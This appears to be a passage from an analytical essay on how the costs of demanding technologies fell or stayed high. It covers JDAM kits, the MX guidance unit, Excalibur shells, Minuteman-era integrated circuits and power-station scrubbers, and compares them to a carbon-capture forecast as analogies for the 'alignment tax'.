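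Later budget figures were lower than those projections. The War Zone's *Here Is What Each Of The Pentagon’s Air-Launched Missiles And Bombs Actually Cost* lists the unit price of a JDAM kit in the 2021 budget request as $21,000 for the Air Force and $22,208 for the Navy. The Air Force figure is about $12,900 in 1995 dollars. It is a planned price, but if the Air Force paid it, the learning rate since 1997 would be about 3%.

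### The cost of development

JDAM did get much cheaper by another measure, the whole programme's cost per kit, including development and flight tests. In 1995 the Pentagon expected this to be about $30,900. By the final report it was $19,600, counting orders planned up to 2024. Just over half of the fall came from spreading development costs over more kits. Total development cost changed little, from about $630 million in the 1995 plan to $586 million in the end, but the planned number of kits rose from 88,000 to 471,000. Development cost per kit therefore fell from about $7,100 to $1,200.

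## Missile guidance that stayed expensive

Laser and satellite guidance kits both use signals from outside the bomb, and the American services bought them by the thousand. Guidance cost far more, or rose in price, in programmes that lacked one of these advantages.

### The MX guidance unit

The MX, later renamed Peacekeeper, was an American nuclear missile of the 1980s. Its guidance unit had to track the missile's movements without outside signals, such as those from a satellite or laser. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Advanced Inertial Reference Sphere* (1997), a summary that lists Donald MacKenzie's history *Inventing Accuracy* among its sources, calls the unit the most accurate of its kind ever developed. It was about the size of a basketball and had 19,000 parts. Each of its three accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, cost $300,000 in 1989 and took six months to make.

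GAO's *Procurement* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, lists the Air Force's first three production orders from the manufacturer, Northrop. The Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Gets Contract for Key MX Component* reports the fourth.

| Order | Units | Contract value | Price per unit | In 1988 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1984 | 52 | $338.8 million | $6.5 million | $7.4 million |
| June 1986 | 30 | $164.5 million | $5.5 million | $5.9 million |
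| March 1987 | 31 | $188.5 million | $6.1 million | $6.3 million |
| January 1988 | 21 | $101.4 million | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |

The last column adjusts for consumer prices. Even the cheapest of these units cost more than 400 times as much as JDAM's $11,000 guidance unit, before adjusting for inflation. These prices exclude development. With development and spares included, the Air Force had committed $1.66 billion for 174 units by September 1987, or $9.6 million each.

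The price did fall, by 35% after inflation in under four years, but practice in the factory probably explains only part of that. The Air Force paid only $3.4 million each for 20 spare units under a separate contract, which suggests that the main orders covered more than hardware. Between March 1987 and January 1988, the price fell by 24% after inflation while total orders rose by only 12%, from 174 to 195. At the 20% learning rate of Wright's aeroplanes, that much extra production would have saved less than 4%. Competition is a more likely cause. On the day it placed the January order, the Air Force also gave Rockwell a $61 million contract to make the same unit, and it expected the competition to save $38 million on later purchases.

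Production was too small for a learning curve to lower the price much. The Air Force planned to buy 305 units in all, including those for development and spares, and had ordered 99 by the end of the first production order. Going from 99 to 305 is 1.6 doublings, which at a 20% learning rate would cut the price by 30%. Other customers could not add enough demand either. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, there is no known use besides long-range nuclear missiles that needs both this accuracy and this independence from outside signals. Users who can rely on a satellite signal get high accuracy for a small fraction of the price.

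Haste and bad management made matters worse. Congress withheld production money in 1982 because the Pentagon had not found a convincing place to base the missile, and released it a year later without moving the 1986 deadline. That left 21 months instead of 29 to deliver the first guidance unit. Northrop started production in April 1984 but did not deliver a prototype of the version designed for easier manufacture until October 1985. Its suppliers struggled to make enough electronic parts that could withstand nuclear radiation.

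By September 1987 Northrop had delivered 62 production units, on average 136 days late. Of the 64 units fit for operational missiles, 35 had failed at least once after delivery, and 10 of the 28 missiles in silos were out of service because they lacked a working unit. The Los Angeles Times' *Northrop Managers Behind MX Foul-Ups, Trio Testifies* reports that one Northrop manager told Congress he had been hired to set up a fictitious business to buy parts outside the normal purchasing system. Northrop disputed other allegations about the unit's reliability, citing its success in all 17 test flights.

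The Air Force had rushed the laser-guided bomb, a much simpler product, in a similar way without serious trouble. It completed the formal qualification review for the MX only after Northrop had delivered 28 units.

How much of the MX unit's accuracy was worth the money is unclear. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the unit caused only about 1% of the missile's total inaccuracy, so a perfect one would not have measurably improved the missile's aim. Most of its precision was used to keep the missile aligned on the ground before launch, again without an outside reference. The need to work without one therefore seems to have added at least as much to the cost as the need for accuracy in flight.

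### Excalibur and the cost of cancelled orders

Excalibur is an artillery shell that uses satellite guidance, as JDAM does. The Army planned to buy 200,000 but repeatedly cut that number. RAND (2012) investigated how the price changed after the cuts.

| Plan | Shells to be bought | Production cost per shell | Including development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 76,408 | $48,800 | $57,900 |
| 2003 | 61,483 | $45,500 | $59,900 |
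| 2004 | 30,000 | $39,900 | $68,900 |
| 2007 | 30,000 | $44,400 | $74,500 |
| August 2010 | 6,905 | $94,800 | $211,300 |

All the prices are in 2007 dollars. The last column also counts the few hundred shells that the Army bought for development tests.

Excalibur's development cost hardly changed between the 2007 and 2010 plans, at a little over $900 million. It came to about $31,000 per shell in the 2007 plan, which called for 30,000 shells, and about $123,000 per shell in the 2010 plan, which called for far fewer. That rise accounts for two-thirds of the $137,000 increase in the full cost of a shell. The Army had already spent most of the development money, so cancelling shells could not recover it. JDAM's orders grew, which lowered its development cost per unit.

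Production cost per shell also doubled. The Army cancelled 77% of the shells in the 2007 plan but saved only about half of the production money. The cancelled shells would mostly have been the last and cheapest ones, and on the plan's figures they would have cost an average of $29,000 each. The Army had also bought more of the expensive early version than it intended, to meet an urgent request from Iraq and Afghanistan.

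The 2007 price may never have been realistic, though. Between 2002 and 2004, the estimated production cost of a shell fell even though the Army cut its planned order by 61%. RAND took this as a sign that the early estimates were poor, so part of the apparent doubling may be a correction of a bad forecast. Still, the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2013) attributes most of the rise in full unit cost since the first official baseline to the smaller order ($142,000 of $160,000, not adjusted for inflation).

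RAND also examined why the Army wanted fewer shells. The early cuts appear to have been about money. Before the last cut, a review compared Excalibur with the Army's other guided weapons, and troops were reportedly using few of the early shells. Excalibur's accuracy also reduced the number needed, since one shell could do the work of many. A better product can therefore shrink the production run that would have made it cheaper. A high price can also start a spiral by leading to a smaller order, which raises the price again.

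The Army brought Excalibur's price down by having the shell redesigned. From 2008 it paid two companies to develop competing versions, and in 2010 it chose Raytheon's. The Department of Defense credits the competition with pushing Raytheon to simplify manufacturing and use cheaper materials without sacrificing performance. In December 2012 the Army agreed to a fixed price of $68,400 per shell. Australia had paid about $108,000 each for 250 of an earlier version in 2008. The price then kept pace with inflation. The Army requested 973 shells for $73 million, or $75,000 each, in its budget document *Proj 155mm Extended Range M982* (2018). Excalibur thus got cheaper after its orders collapsed, though nobody recovered the development cost.

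### Established missiles and their replacements

Annual order size had little visible effect on JDAM's contract prices, but it mattered more in other missile programmes. *Cost Estimating and Affordability Case Study* (Mortlock, 2023) describes how Pentagon analysts used data from 12 of these programmes to separate the effect of annual order size from that of cumulative production. Cost fell by 12% with each doubling of cumulative production and by another 10% with each doubling of the annual rate. If both double, a $100 missile falls to about $79, close to the 20% saving Wright found for aeroplanes. If annual orders then drop back to their old level, the price rises to $88, which an analyst who attributed the whole fall to experience would not expect.

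The analysts were checking the budget for a missile to replace the Hellfire, which American helicopters carry. In 2004 the Army and Navy expected the new missile to cost $108,000, but the analysts expected $153,000. The Pentagon later cancelled it and developed another replacement, the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile. The War Zone lists the prices in the 2021 budget request for the Hellfire, the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile, and the air-launched cruise missile that Lockheed Martin had offered for $275,000 in the late 1990s.

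| Missile | Earlier price or forecast | In 2021 dollars | 2021 budget request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire | $86,900 | $125,000 | $31,000 to $213,000 |
| Hellfire's replacement | $108,000 to $153,000 | $155,000 to $219,000 | $243,000 to $325,000 |
| Air-launched cruise missile | $275,000 | $460,000 | $1.27 million |

The third column adjusts for inflation using consumer prices and treats Mortlock's figures as 2004 dollars. Four of the five Hellfire prices in the request were below the older missile's inflation-adjusted average, so this established design may well have become cheaper. The exception was the Army's regular order, at $213,000 a missile, whereas the Army expected to pay $76,000 a missile in a much larger supplementary order. The 10% rate effect could explain that gap only if the orders differed enormously in size, so the regular order probably included fixed costs or a different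 mix of versions. The earlier average may also include costs that the budget prices leave out.

Both newer weapons cost more than forecast. The replacement for the Hellfire was still early in production in 2021, and its price could fall as its makers gain experience. The cruise missile's average price includes versions with a longer range than the one Lockheed Martin first offered, so it does not show what the original missile would have cost by then. The services were paying for more capability each time, so the new prices do not show whether the old capability became cheaper.

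### Fighter aircraft and rising requirements

Fighter aircraft show how far prices can rise. In 1979 Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official, found that the price of a new fighter had risen roughly tenfold every 20 years since 1910. He calculated that by 2054 the entire defence budget would buy a single aircraft. *Updating Augustine's Law*, a 2024 analysis by the Washington research organisation CSIS, extends the series. The F-35 cost an average of $140 million by 2016, and the secretary of the Air Force estimated $300 million for its planned successor. Neither Augustine nor CSIS adjusted for inflation, but a tenfold rise in 20 years is about 12% a year, far faster than consumer prices have usually risen.

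Augustine compared different aircraft, so the cost of building each one could still have fallen steeply as manufacturers gained experience. The labour needed to build each B-17 fell steeply during a period when, on his figures, each new generation of aircraft cost more than the last. A given level of performance can get cheaper while a buyer's spending rises, because the buyer keeps paying for more performance. Rosenblatt's comparison with precision guidance works best if the alignment requirement is stable and many copies of a system share it. If each new model has to meet a stricter standard, fighters could be the closer parallel.

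Performance can improve without a higher price. CSIS cites a 2009 Pentagon study that found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with almost no growth in cost. CSIS attributes the contrast with weapons partly to mergers among weapons makers, contracts that reimburse a company's costs, and the way the Pentagon sets requirements. It also cites an estimate from NASA's standard cost model that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 as a normal government programme would cost $4 billion. SpaceX spent about $400 million, including the cost of the smaller rocket that came before it. The model was based on data from expensive programmes, so its estimate included the cost of the way those programmes were run.

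Recent attempts to build cheap weapons usually start from a new, smaller design. *Beast in the Machine* (Dougherty, 2026) describes precision guidance spreading into ever smaller and cheaper weapons, which lets a buyer avoid the old product's requirements along with its price. Keeping the new requirements modest is harder. The Air Force's Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft programme set out to build an uncrewed aircraft for $3 million. Within eight years, the estimate for the aircraft that grew out of it had reached $25 million to $30 million, eight to ten times the original target. The Air Force can still call the aircraft affordable because it is about a tenth of the price of the planned crewed fighter.

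## Reliable electronics for the Minuteman missile

The Minuteman, a nuclear missile the United States began developing in the late 1950s, is the strongest defence example of a strict requirement helping to make a technology cheap for everyone. Its guidance system had to run for years without breaking down. To get parts that reliable, the Air Force and its contractor pushed suppliers to improve their manufacturing. The Air Force then became one of the first large buyers of integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on a single chip. By 1967 other customers were buying more of these chips than the government.

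### Why the missile needed reliable parts

Military electronics had become unreliable because they contained so many more components. The B-58 bomber of the 1950s had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command history from about 1965. Complex airborne equipment occasionally ran for only minutes between failures. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the chip industry, cites a 1952 study which found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of vacuum tube problems.

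Transistors were more rugged than tubes, but they had to meet higher demands in the Minuteman. The missile stood in an underground silo, ready to launch at the first sign of an attack. Some guidance components, such as gyroscopes, took hours to warm up, so much of the electronics had to stay on all the time.

The number of parts matters because any one part's failure can stop the system. Suppose a guidance system has 10,000 parts, and each fails once in a million hours on average. The system then fails every 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 hours, or about every four days. If each repair takes a day, only 81% of the missiles are ready at any moment, and the Air Force needs 124 missiles to keep 100 ready. With parts a hundred times as reliable, the system runs for nearly 14 months between failures, and 101 missiles are enough. The Air Force would save 23 missiles and most of the repairs, so it could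 afford to pay a lot more for each part.

### The parts programme

In late 1959 Autonetics began a programme to improve the parts it bought for the Minuteman's guidance and flight controls. It wanted them to be about 100 times as reliable as existing ones, according to Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (2000), which reprints a 1960 report. Autonetics planned to station specialists in every supplier's factory to watch production, find weaknesses in quality control and get them corrected. It also gave each component a serial number and kept a record of its manufacturing history. When a part failed, engineers could look up how the supplier had made it and correct the process to prevent the same fault in later parts.

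Testing finished parts could not have achieved this alone, because proving that a part is very reliable takes a huge amount of testing. If a type of part fails at a constant rate, once every m hours on average, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours of testing is e^(−T/m). That chance drops to 5% when T is about three times m. To be 95% confident that parts fail no more than once in a million hours on average, engineers therefore need about 3 million hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340 parts running for a year. They need 34,000 parts running for a year if the parts must be a hundred times as reliable. The cost of proving reliability rises in proportion to the reliability required, and only a buyer with very large orders can spread it over enough parts to keep the cost per part low.

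Large orders also help make the parts reliable. *Strict control kept out semiconductor flaws*, an article about the Apollo 11 moon landing, describes how chip makers inspected each device before sealing it, ran every part for a while to expose early faults, and set up separate facilities for high-reliability work. One person it quotes considered a smoothly running process the key to reliability and said, "You must have constant production."

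Electronic Design gives neither the cost of the Minuteman programme nor the failure rate it reached, so the hundredfold improvement is only a target. Figures for the integrated circuits that came next show large gains. By mid-1964 Fairchild, a leading chip maker, had recorded five failures in the first 6.7 million hours of its own life tests and three in the next 26 million, on newer chips. The failure rate fell more than sixfold, though eight failures are too few to measure the improvement precisely. By then the chips in the Apollo guidance computer had run for 19 million hours with two failures, one of which happened when someone moved the computer.

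### The first large orders for chips

In 1958 the Air Force wanted a new kind of electronics that would be at least ten times as reliable as existing components, much smaller, and cheaper. The integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments first demonstrated that year, could eventually meet all three demands. Many failures occurred in the connections between components, and a chip has far fewer separate connections. It also promised to be cheaper, as Slomovic explains, because most of the expense lay in processing the silicon and packaging it, so adding components to a chip did not raise its cost in proportion. Better reliability and lower cost therefore came from the same change in design, which is not true of most safety equipment.

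In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of its Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for an improved missile, the Minuteman II. *Minuteman integrated circuits* (Platzek and Kilby, 1964) describes how the missile contractor and the chip maker had to work closely together to design custom chips for the missile's computer.

Slomovic reproduces the yearly sales figures from a 1971 study by the economist John Tilton. The last column is the difference between the first two.

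| Year | All US shipments of integrated circuits | Bought by the federal government | Government share | Bought by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $0 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $1 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $6 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $70 million |
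| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $130 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $197 million |

The government figures include NASA and several civilian agencies, and Tilton estimated those for the first three years. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011) gives a government share of only 55% for 1965, from other sources, so the exact timing of the decline is uncertain. The government's own purchases kept growing, so its share fell because other customers arrived.

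A single order could be huge compared with the market. BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reported that a division of North American Aviation, the parent company of Autonetics, had ordered $16 million of integrated circuits, as much as the whole industry had shipped two years earlier.

Prices fell quickly. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average price of a chip at $20 in 1963 and projected that it would be $1 by 1970. One simple Fairchild chip already cost 99 cents. Most of that series was a forecast, but it allows a rough check on the learning rate. If the price fell at a steady pace throughout, it was about $2.35 in 1968. Dividing each year's shipments by that year's price gives a cumulative total of 0.9 million chips by the end of 1963 and 236 million by the end of 1968, which is eight doublings. The price fell by 88% over the same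 period, so the learning rate was

1 − 0.12^(1/8) ≈ 23% per doubling

This agrees with Tilton's own estimate, reported by Mowery, that the production cost of early semiconductor devices fell by 20% to 30% per doubling of production, a rate similar to that of Wright's aeroplanes. Chips got so much cheaper because their production doubled eight times in five years. The MX guidance unit had hardly any customers, so fewer than two doublings remained after its first production order.

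### Whether military demand caused the fall

Mowery argues that military orders let companies move quickly down the learning curve, until chips were cheap enough to create a large commercial market. An online history, History of Computer Communications, calls government support essential to the market's take-off. According to the economist Richard Levin, whose work Slomovic summarises, the government helped in several ways besides buying in volume. It paid high prices for the first units, which made it worthwhile for companies to enter the business, paid in instalments as work progressed, and gave manufacturers detailed feedback.

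The military also required each supplier to arrange for a second company that could make an identical chip. Competitors had to exchange designs and manufacturing knowledge, and no supplier could rely on being the only one. By May 1964, the trade magazine Electronics (1964) asked in a headline whether a price war had begun. JDAM's manufacturer had no rival, so it faced much less pressure to pass on its savings.

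IBM's decision not to use integrated circuits in its System/360 computers is the best evidence that commercial buyers would not have acted as early. In 1960 IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company. If it thought chips were too risky, few other businesses were likely to place the first big orders. From 1962 to 1964 the government bought 89% of the integrated circuits American companies shipped.

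The evidence that the military helped integrated circuits by funding research is weaker than the evidence that it helped by buying them. Texas Instruments developed Kilby's first circuit without government funding, while the armed services were backing other ideas. The Army spent $26 million on stacks of tiny modules, and the Air Force favoured "molecular electronics", in which a single piece of material would do the work of a whole circuit without containing recognisable components. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract only after Kilby had shown that his approach worked. The commander of Air Force Systems Command, in the foreword to the history it produced, nevertheless attributed the birth of integrated circuits to wise policy in the Department of Defense, the Air Force's management and the response of industry. Slomovic also quotes a 1977 report from the Massachusetts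 Institute of Technology, which concluded that substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors had resulted directly from defence-sponsored projects.

These findings count against Rosenblatt's emphasis on military research, but they are consistent with the idea that a demanding customer can bring costs down. Texas Instruments spent its own money partly because it expected the military to buy the result. Mowery compares the prospect of military contracts to a prize.

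Commercial demand would probably have made chips cheap eventually. Texas Instruments knew that chips had commercial potential and built a small computer early on to demonstrate it. Private purchases grew from about $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968, and orders from calculator manufacturers, not the military, led to the first microprocessor in 1971. Military orders most likely brought the fall in price forward by some years. We cannot work out how many from the production figures, because output grew too steadily to separate the effect of practice from that of time.

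It is also hard to say how much of the fall in costs came from the reliability work and how much from the size of the orders. Reliability work most plausibly lowered costs by raising yield, the percentage of chips that work when they leave the factory. Slomovic gives typical yields of 8.9% for a new product and 25.9% for a mature one. If a company spends $1,000 to make 100 chips, each working chip costs $112 at the lower yield and $39 at the higher one. Cleaner and more consistent manufacturing should raise yield and also prevent failures in use, since some of the same defects cause chips to fail in the factory and later in use. A company that improves its process to satisfy a missile contractor can then sell cheaper chips to its other customers.

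### How military parts became a burden

Military buyers had always paid more. In the middle and late 1950s the average semiconductor device cost them about twice what it cost private customers, according to government figures that Slomovic cites. While the military dominated the market, manufacturers had good reason to accept its demands. By 1979 it accounted for only 10% of semiconductor sales by companies that sold on the open market, and they found its requirements a nuisance. The military wanted chips that worked over a wider range of temperatures and radiation levels, came with a strict and highly specific programme of reliability checks, and stayed in production for the whole life of a weapon.

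Commercial chips had meanwhile improved so quickly that by the 1970s military chips, which could withstand harsher conditions, often performed worse. In 1980 the Pentagon started a programme to develop advanced military chips. It planned to spend just over $200 million over six years but spent nearly $900 million over ten. Mowery judges that the programme failed to meet its objectives because commercial customers by then controlled the industry's direction. In 1988, by Slomovic's account, only one aircraft was receiving the new chips. Managers of other weapons did not want to risk an untried technology, and the chips still cost more than older ones.

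Parts with a long record of reliability were of limited use once the technology changed. On a later Minuteman project, the prime contractor gave the computer company UNIVAC a list of preferred parts that earlier contractors had used. According to an engineering account on the VIP Club's website, UNIVAC could use hardly any of the listed semiconductors because its design needed newer devices. Some of the new technologies needed special attention because engineers considered them risky. The Air Force's earlier spending on assurance had given it confidence in particular parts, but much of that confidence did not transfer to their replacements.

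By the 1990s the Pentagon was trying to undo the system of separate parts and procedures. William Perry, the secretary of defence, said that military specifications had isolated the defence industry from the rest of American business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*, the results were higher costs, slower responses and weapons whose technology was older than that in new commercial products. In *Specifications & Standards*, a Department of Defense memorandum of 29 June 1994, Perry told the services to describe the performance they needed and let contractors decide how to achieve it. If that was impractical, they were to use a commercial standard. They could use a military specification only as a last resort and with a waiver. He also told them to rely more on control of the manufacturing process and less on government testing and inspection,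 much as Autonetics had done with its suppliers.

The saving took time. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) noted that the Department of Defense had been trying to reduce its reliance on military specifications for more than 20 years, with only modest success. A later department memorandum extended the change to existing contracts one factory at a time, because it was inefficient for a plant to run several systems for the same purpose. The department held 4,400 contracts with McDonnell Douglas alone. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that the department acknowledged the cost of switching would often cancel out the short-term savings and did not plan to pay that cost. A new design could save money by starting with commercial parts. JDAM saved $1,600 per kit by using industrial-grade electronics.

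Perry made an exception for the Navy's nuclear reactors. The official in charge of them could still decide which specifications and standards they had to meet.

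## Power-station scrubbers and the carbon-capture forecast based on them

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, which harms people's health and causes acid rain, from a coal-fired power station's smoke before it leaves the chimney. The station's owner gains almost nothing from it, because the plant can sell just as much electricity without one. The Air Force, by contrast, paid for reliable electronics because they kept more missiles ready to launch. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004) point out in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* that there is no significant demand for such equipment unless governments require it. Nearly the whole cost of a scrubber is therefore overhead, so scrubbers are a closer parallel to the alignment tax than guidance kits, which buyers wanted for their own sake.

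Edward Rubin of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues measured how quickly scrubbers got cheaper, then used the result to predict the cost of carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from smoke so operators can store it underground. We can compare their forecast with what happened.

### How far the cost fell

The usual scrubber treats the smoke with a mixture of limestone and water. Rubin and colleagues compared costs for a standard 500-megawatt power station that burned coal with 3.5% sulphur and removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide. They relied on studies by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, and later ones by the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body. Both organisations used consistent assumptions and priced the designs that power companies were installing at the time.

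In 1976 a scrubber cost $254 per kilowatt of plant capacity (in 1997 dollars), or $127 million for the standard plant. The cost then fell by 11% each time the world's total scrubber capacity doubled. Three doublings at that rate reduce the cost for the standard plant to about $90 million, compared with $65 million at the 20% rate of Wright's aeroplanes.

The curve accounts for 79% of the variation in the cost estimates (R² = 0.79), which is a decent fit, but there are only a handful of estimates, from 1976 to 1995. IEAGHG's *Estimating the Future Trends in the Cost of CO2 Capture Technologies* (2006), which Rubin's group wrote for an international research programme, gives a learning rate of 13% for the same standard plant. It also found that a curve that starts flat and then steepens fits the data better than a constant learning rate.

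Rubin and colleagues found a similar rate, 12%, for equipment that removes 80% of a plant's nitrogen oxides by mixing the smoke with ammonia and passing it over a catalyst. The catalyst's price halved in ten years. Its main metals did not get systematically cheaper over that time, so raw materials do not explain the fall.

However, part of the saving came from dropping cautious early assumptions. The nitrogen-oxide curve starts in 1983, ten years before any American coal plant had the equipment. Engineers feared that high-sulphur American coal would cause problems, so the first cost estimates assumed conservative, expensive designs. Experience abroad, and later in the United States, showed that cheaper designs would work.

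The starting point affects estimates of running costs even more. Between the early 1980s and the 1990s, the projected cost of running the nitrogen-oxide equipment fell by more than 80%. But the earliest projections assumed that a catalyst would last only a year, which was all that manufacturers guaranteed, and catalysts actually lasted several times longer. The learning rate for these running costs is 28% in one of the group's publications and 42% in another. For scrubbers, projected running costs fell by 40% in 13 years. All these figures are engineers' expectations for new plants, because a plant's lifetime running costs can't be checked until decades later.

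The 11% learning rate understates progress in one respect. By the early 2000s the best scrubbers could remove 98% to 99% of the sulphur dioxide, so they let through at most a fifth as much as the standard plant. Rubin and colleagues calculated the rate for a fixed job, so it doesn't include this improvement.

### Strict rules and sustained research

In 1971 the US government limited sulphur dioxide from new coal plants to about a quarter of the average emission rate at the time. Owners could comply by burning low-sulphur coal. A 1979 rule required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of the gas whatever coal they burned, so in effect each needed a scrubber. Japanese companies had installed the first modern scrubbers in the late 1960s, and in 1983 Germany required them on all existing large coal plants. By 2004 about 30% of American coal capacity had scrubbers.

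Rubin and colleagues attribute most of the fall in cost to better technology. Engineers learned to control the chemistry, chose more suitable materials and simplified the vessel where the limestone meets the smoke. Many of these improvements came from sustained research programmes. Competition between sellers may also have lowered prices.

*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that rules, and the expectation of rules, did more to prompt invention than public research spending did. The strictness of the rules influenced which techniques companies pursued, and widespread installation gave operators the experience to improve them. Rosenblatt's account of precision guidance starts with investment in research, whereas the law gave companies a reason to research scrubbers by creating customers for them.

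The design of the rules also affected which aspects of scrubbers improved. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, a study of patents and plant records, found that the older requirements encouraged inventions that made scrubbers cheaper to run, but found little evidence that those inventions removed more pollution. An owner who already met the required removal percentage had little to gain from exceeding it. A 1990 law then introduced tradable permits, which let cleaner plants sell the ones they didn't need. Inventions patented in the 1990s did improve removal. *Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation* (2005) found that scrubbers installed under the new law were also cheaper to buy.

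Permits also let owners avoid buying scrubbers. Many switched to low-sulphur coal, and during the 1990s American companies added scrubbers to only 14 existing units, according to Power Magazine's *Plant Economics*. The cost of cutting pollution can therefore fall because companies find a substitute for the safety equipment, and a learning curve for the equipment would not show that saving.

### Why the cost rose first

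The 11% curve begins in 1976, after the cost of scrubbers had gone up. In the late 1960s, sellers and analysts based their cost estimates on laboratory work and small pilot plants. They had very little data on corrosion and assumed that cheap materials would be good enough. Full-sized scrubbers then corroded, clogged with mineral scale and broke down too often for a power station that had to run reliably. Engineers switched to more expensive designs, and estimates rose considerably. IEAGHG adds that the rules led companies to install the first generation of scrubbers quickly and widely, which left little time to learn from early mistakes.

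*Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2007) compared seven technologies, including scrubbers, gas-fired power stations and plants that liquefy natural gas. It had cost data from before commercial use for four of them, and all four became more expensive early in commercial use. Published learning rates often leave this period out.

Some of the increase in scrubber costs corrected forecasts that were too low, since nobody had built a full-sized scrubber at the early prices. JDAM's first official estimates were too high, which exaggerated the later saving. Still, a buyer who budgets from a prototype will probably have to pay more than planned.

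### The shortages of the 2000s

Scrubber prices rose again in the mid-2000s, when the technology was already mature. New rules in 2005 required many American plants to cut sulphur dioxide by fixed dates, so their owners all ordered at once. Power Magazine reported that 180 scrubbers were due to enter service between 2007 and 2010. Chinese companies expected to install another 300 by 2010.

Suppliers could not keep up with demand. Requests for bids that would once have attracted five or six offers sometimes attracted only one or two, and at least one attracted none. The wait for a ball mill, which grinds the limestone, rose from 32 weeks in late 2003 to 75 weeks in April 2007. There were also too few welders, and the price of nickel, which manufacturers use in corrosion-resistant alloys, tripled in little over a year.

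A learning curve based on total installations would have predicted a lower price after so much construction. Scrubber makers may well have been improving, but buyers paid more because demand exceeded supply and materials were expensive. An industry-wide deadline can both give manufacturers the orders they need to learn and cause a shortage.

### The forecast for carbon capture

Scrubbers looked like a good basis for forecasting the cost of carbon capture. Some capture systems wash the smoke with chemicals, much as a scrubber does, and power companies have little reason to buy them without a law or subsidy. The expected learning rate mattered a lot for climate policy. In one scenario from an early model that used the 12% rate for carbon capture, the carbon tax needed in 2050 was 67% lower than if the technology never got cheaper.

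In the more detailed 2007 forecast, Rubin and colleagues divided four types of power station into parts and gave each part the learning rate of a similar older technology. For an ordinary coal plant, they assigned the 11% scrubber rate to the capture unit and 5% to the boiler and turbines, and assumed that the carbon dioxide compressors would not get cheaper. They then added up the costs as the total capacity of such plants grew to 100 gigawatts (GW), or 200 plants of 500 megawatts each.

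The parts of the plant start from different amounts of experience. The researchers assumed 120 GW of experience with boilers of the relevant kind, so another 100 GW is less than one doubling and makes the boilers only about 4% cheaper. They assumed the equivalent of 10 GW for capture units, so the same expansion is about three and a half doublings and cuts the cost of those units by a third. Because mature parts make up most of the plant, the cost of its electricity falls by only 3% to 5% per doubling.

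| Type of plant | Without capture | With capture, initially | With capture, after 100 GW | Fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | $43.3 | $59.1 | $49.9 | 16% | 3–22% |
| Coal, capture from smoke | $44.9 | $73.4 | $62.8 | 14% | 6–21% |
| Coal turned into gas first | $46.8 | $62.6 | $51.5 | 18% | 8–26% |
| Coal burned in oxygen | $44.9 | $78.8 | $71.2 | 10% | 4–15% |

The prices are per megawatt-hour of electricity, in 2002 dollars, and leave out the cost of transporting and storing the carbon dioxide. The range comes from varying the learning rates of the parts by about 50% in either direction.

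In the forecast, the extra cost of capture falls faster than the price of electricity. For the ordinary coal plant, this extra cost drops by 26%, from $28.5 to about $21 per megawatt-hour. But the plant without capture also gets cheaper, so capture still adds about 50% to the price of electricity after 100 GW of capacity, down from 63% at the start. Even if the forecast had come true, a coal plant with capture would have needed a law or a subsidy to compete with one without it.

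Rubin and colleagues knew that costs might rise at first but could not reliably predict by how much. They assumed that the early plants would cost more than estimated, and that costs would return to the estimated level after 3 to 10 GW of capacity had been built, depending on the type of plant. The projected fall begins only after that point. For ordinary coal plants, the point was 5 GW, or ten plants, and the forecast does not include what the owners of those ten would pay above the initial estimate.

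### What happened to the cost of capture

*Assessing the relative costs of high-CCS and low-CCS pathways* (Bacilieri, Black and Way, 2023) examined 40 years of data on carbon capture and storage (CCS) and found no evidence of learning or resulting cost reductions in capture, transport or storage. It concluded that governments should expand CCS quickly but reserve it for essential uses, because relying on it heavily to reach net zero emissions would cost at least $30 trillion more by 2050 than using little of it.

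The climate scientist Myles Allen accepted that costs had not fallen. He called this an important finding and said it raised the question of why existing policies had failed to reduce them. In *Note on "Assessing the relative costs of high-CCS and low-CCS pathways"*, Allen (2023) observed that carbon capture received well under 1% of investment in low-carbon technology, although even the scenarios that used it least required it to expand a hundredfold. He wanted policies that would reduce costs as companies built more. One proposal he cited, a "carbon takeback obligation", would require fossil fuel producers to store a share of the carbon dioxide their products generate. Like the 1979 scrubber rule, it would create demand for the technology by law.

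Allen also disputed the cost comparison. He noted that the two routes differed by only about 20% of the total cost, and he saw no sign that moderate use of capture made energy more expensive. In a published reply, Bacilieri and colleagues (2023) agreed that expansion was urgent but said that their method could not support any conclusion about moderate use. They had set capture costs far below current levels and kept them there to estimate the minimum cost gap between heavy and light use. Their argument against heavy use therefore does not depend on capture costs staying high.

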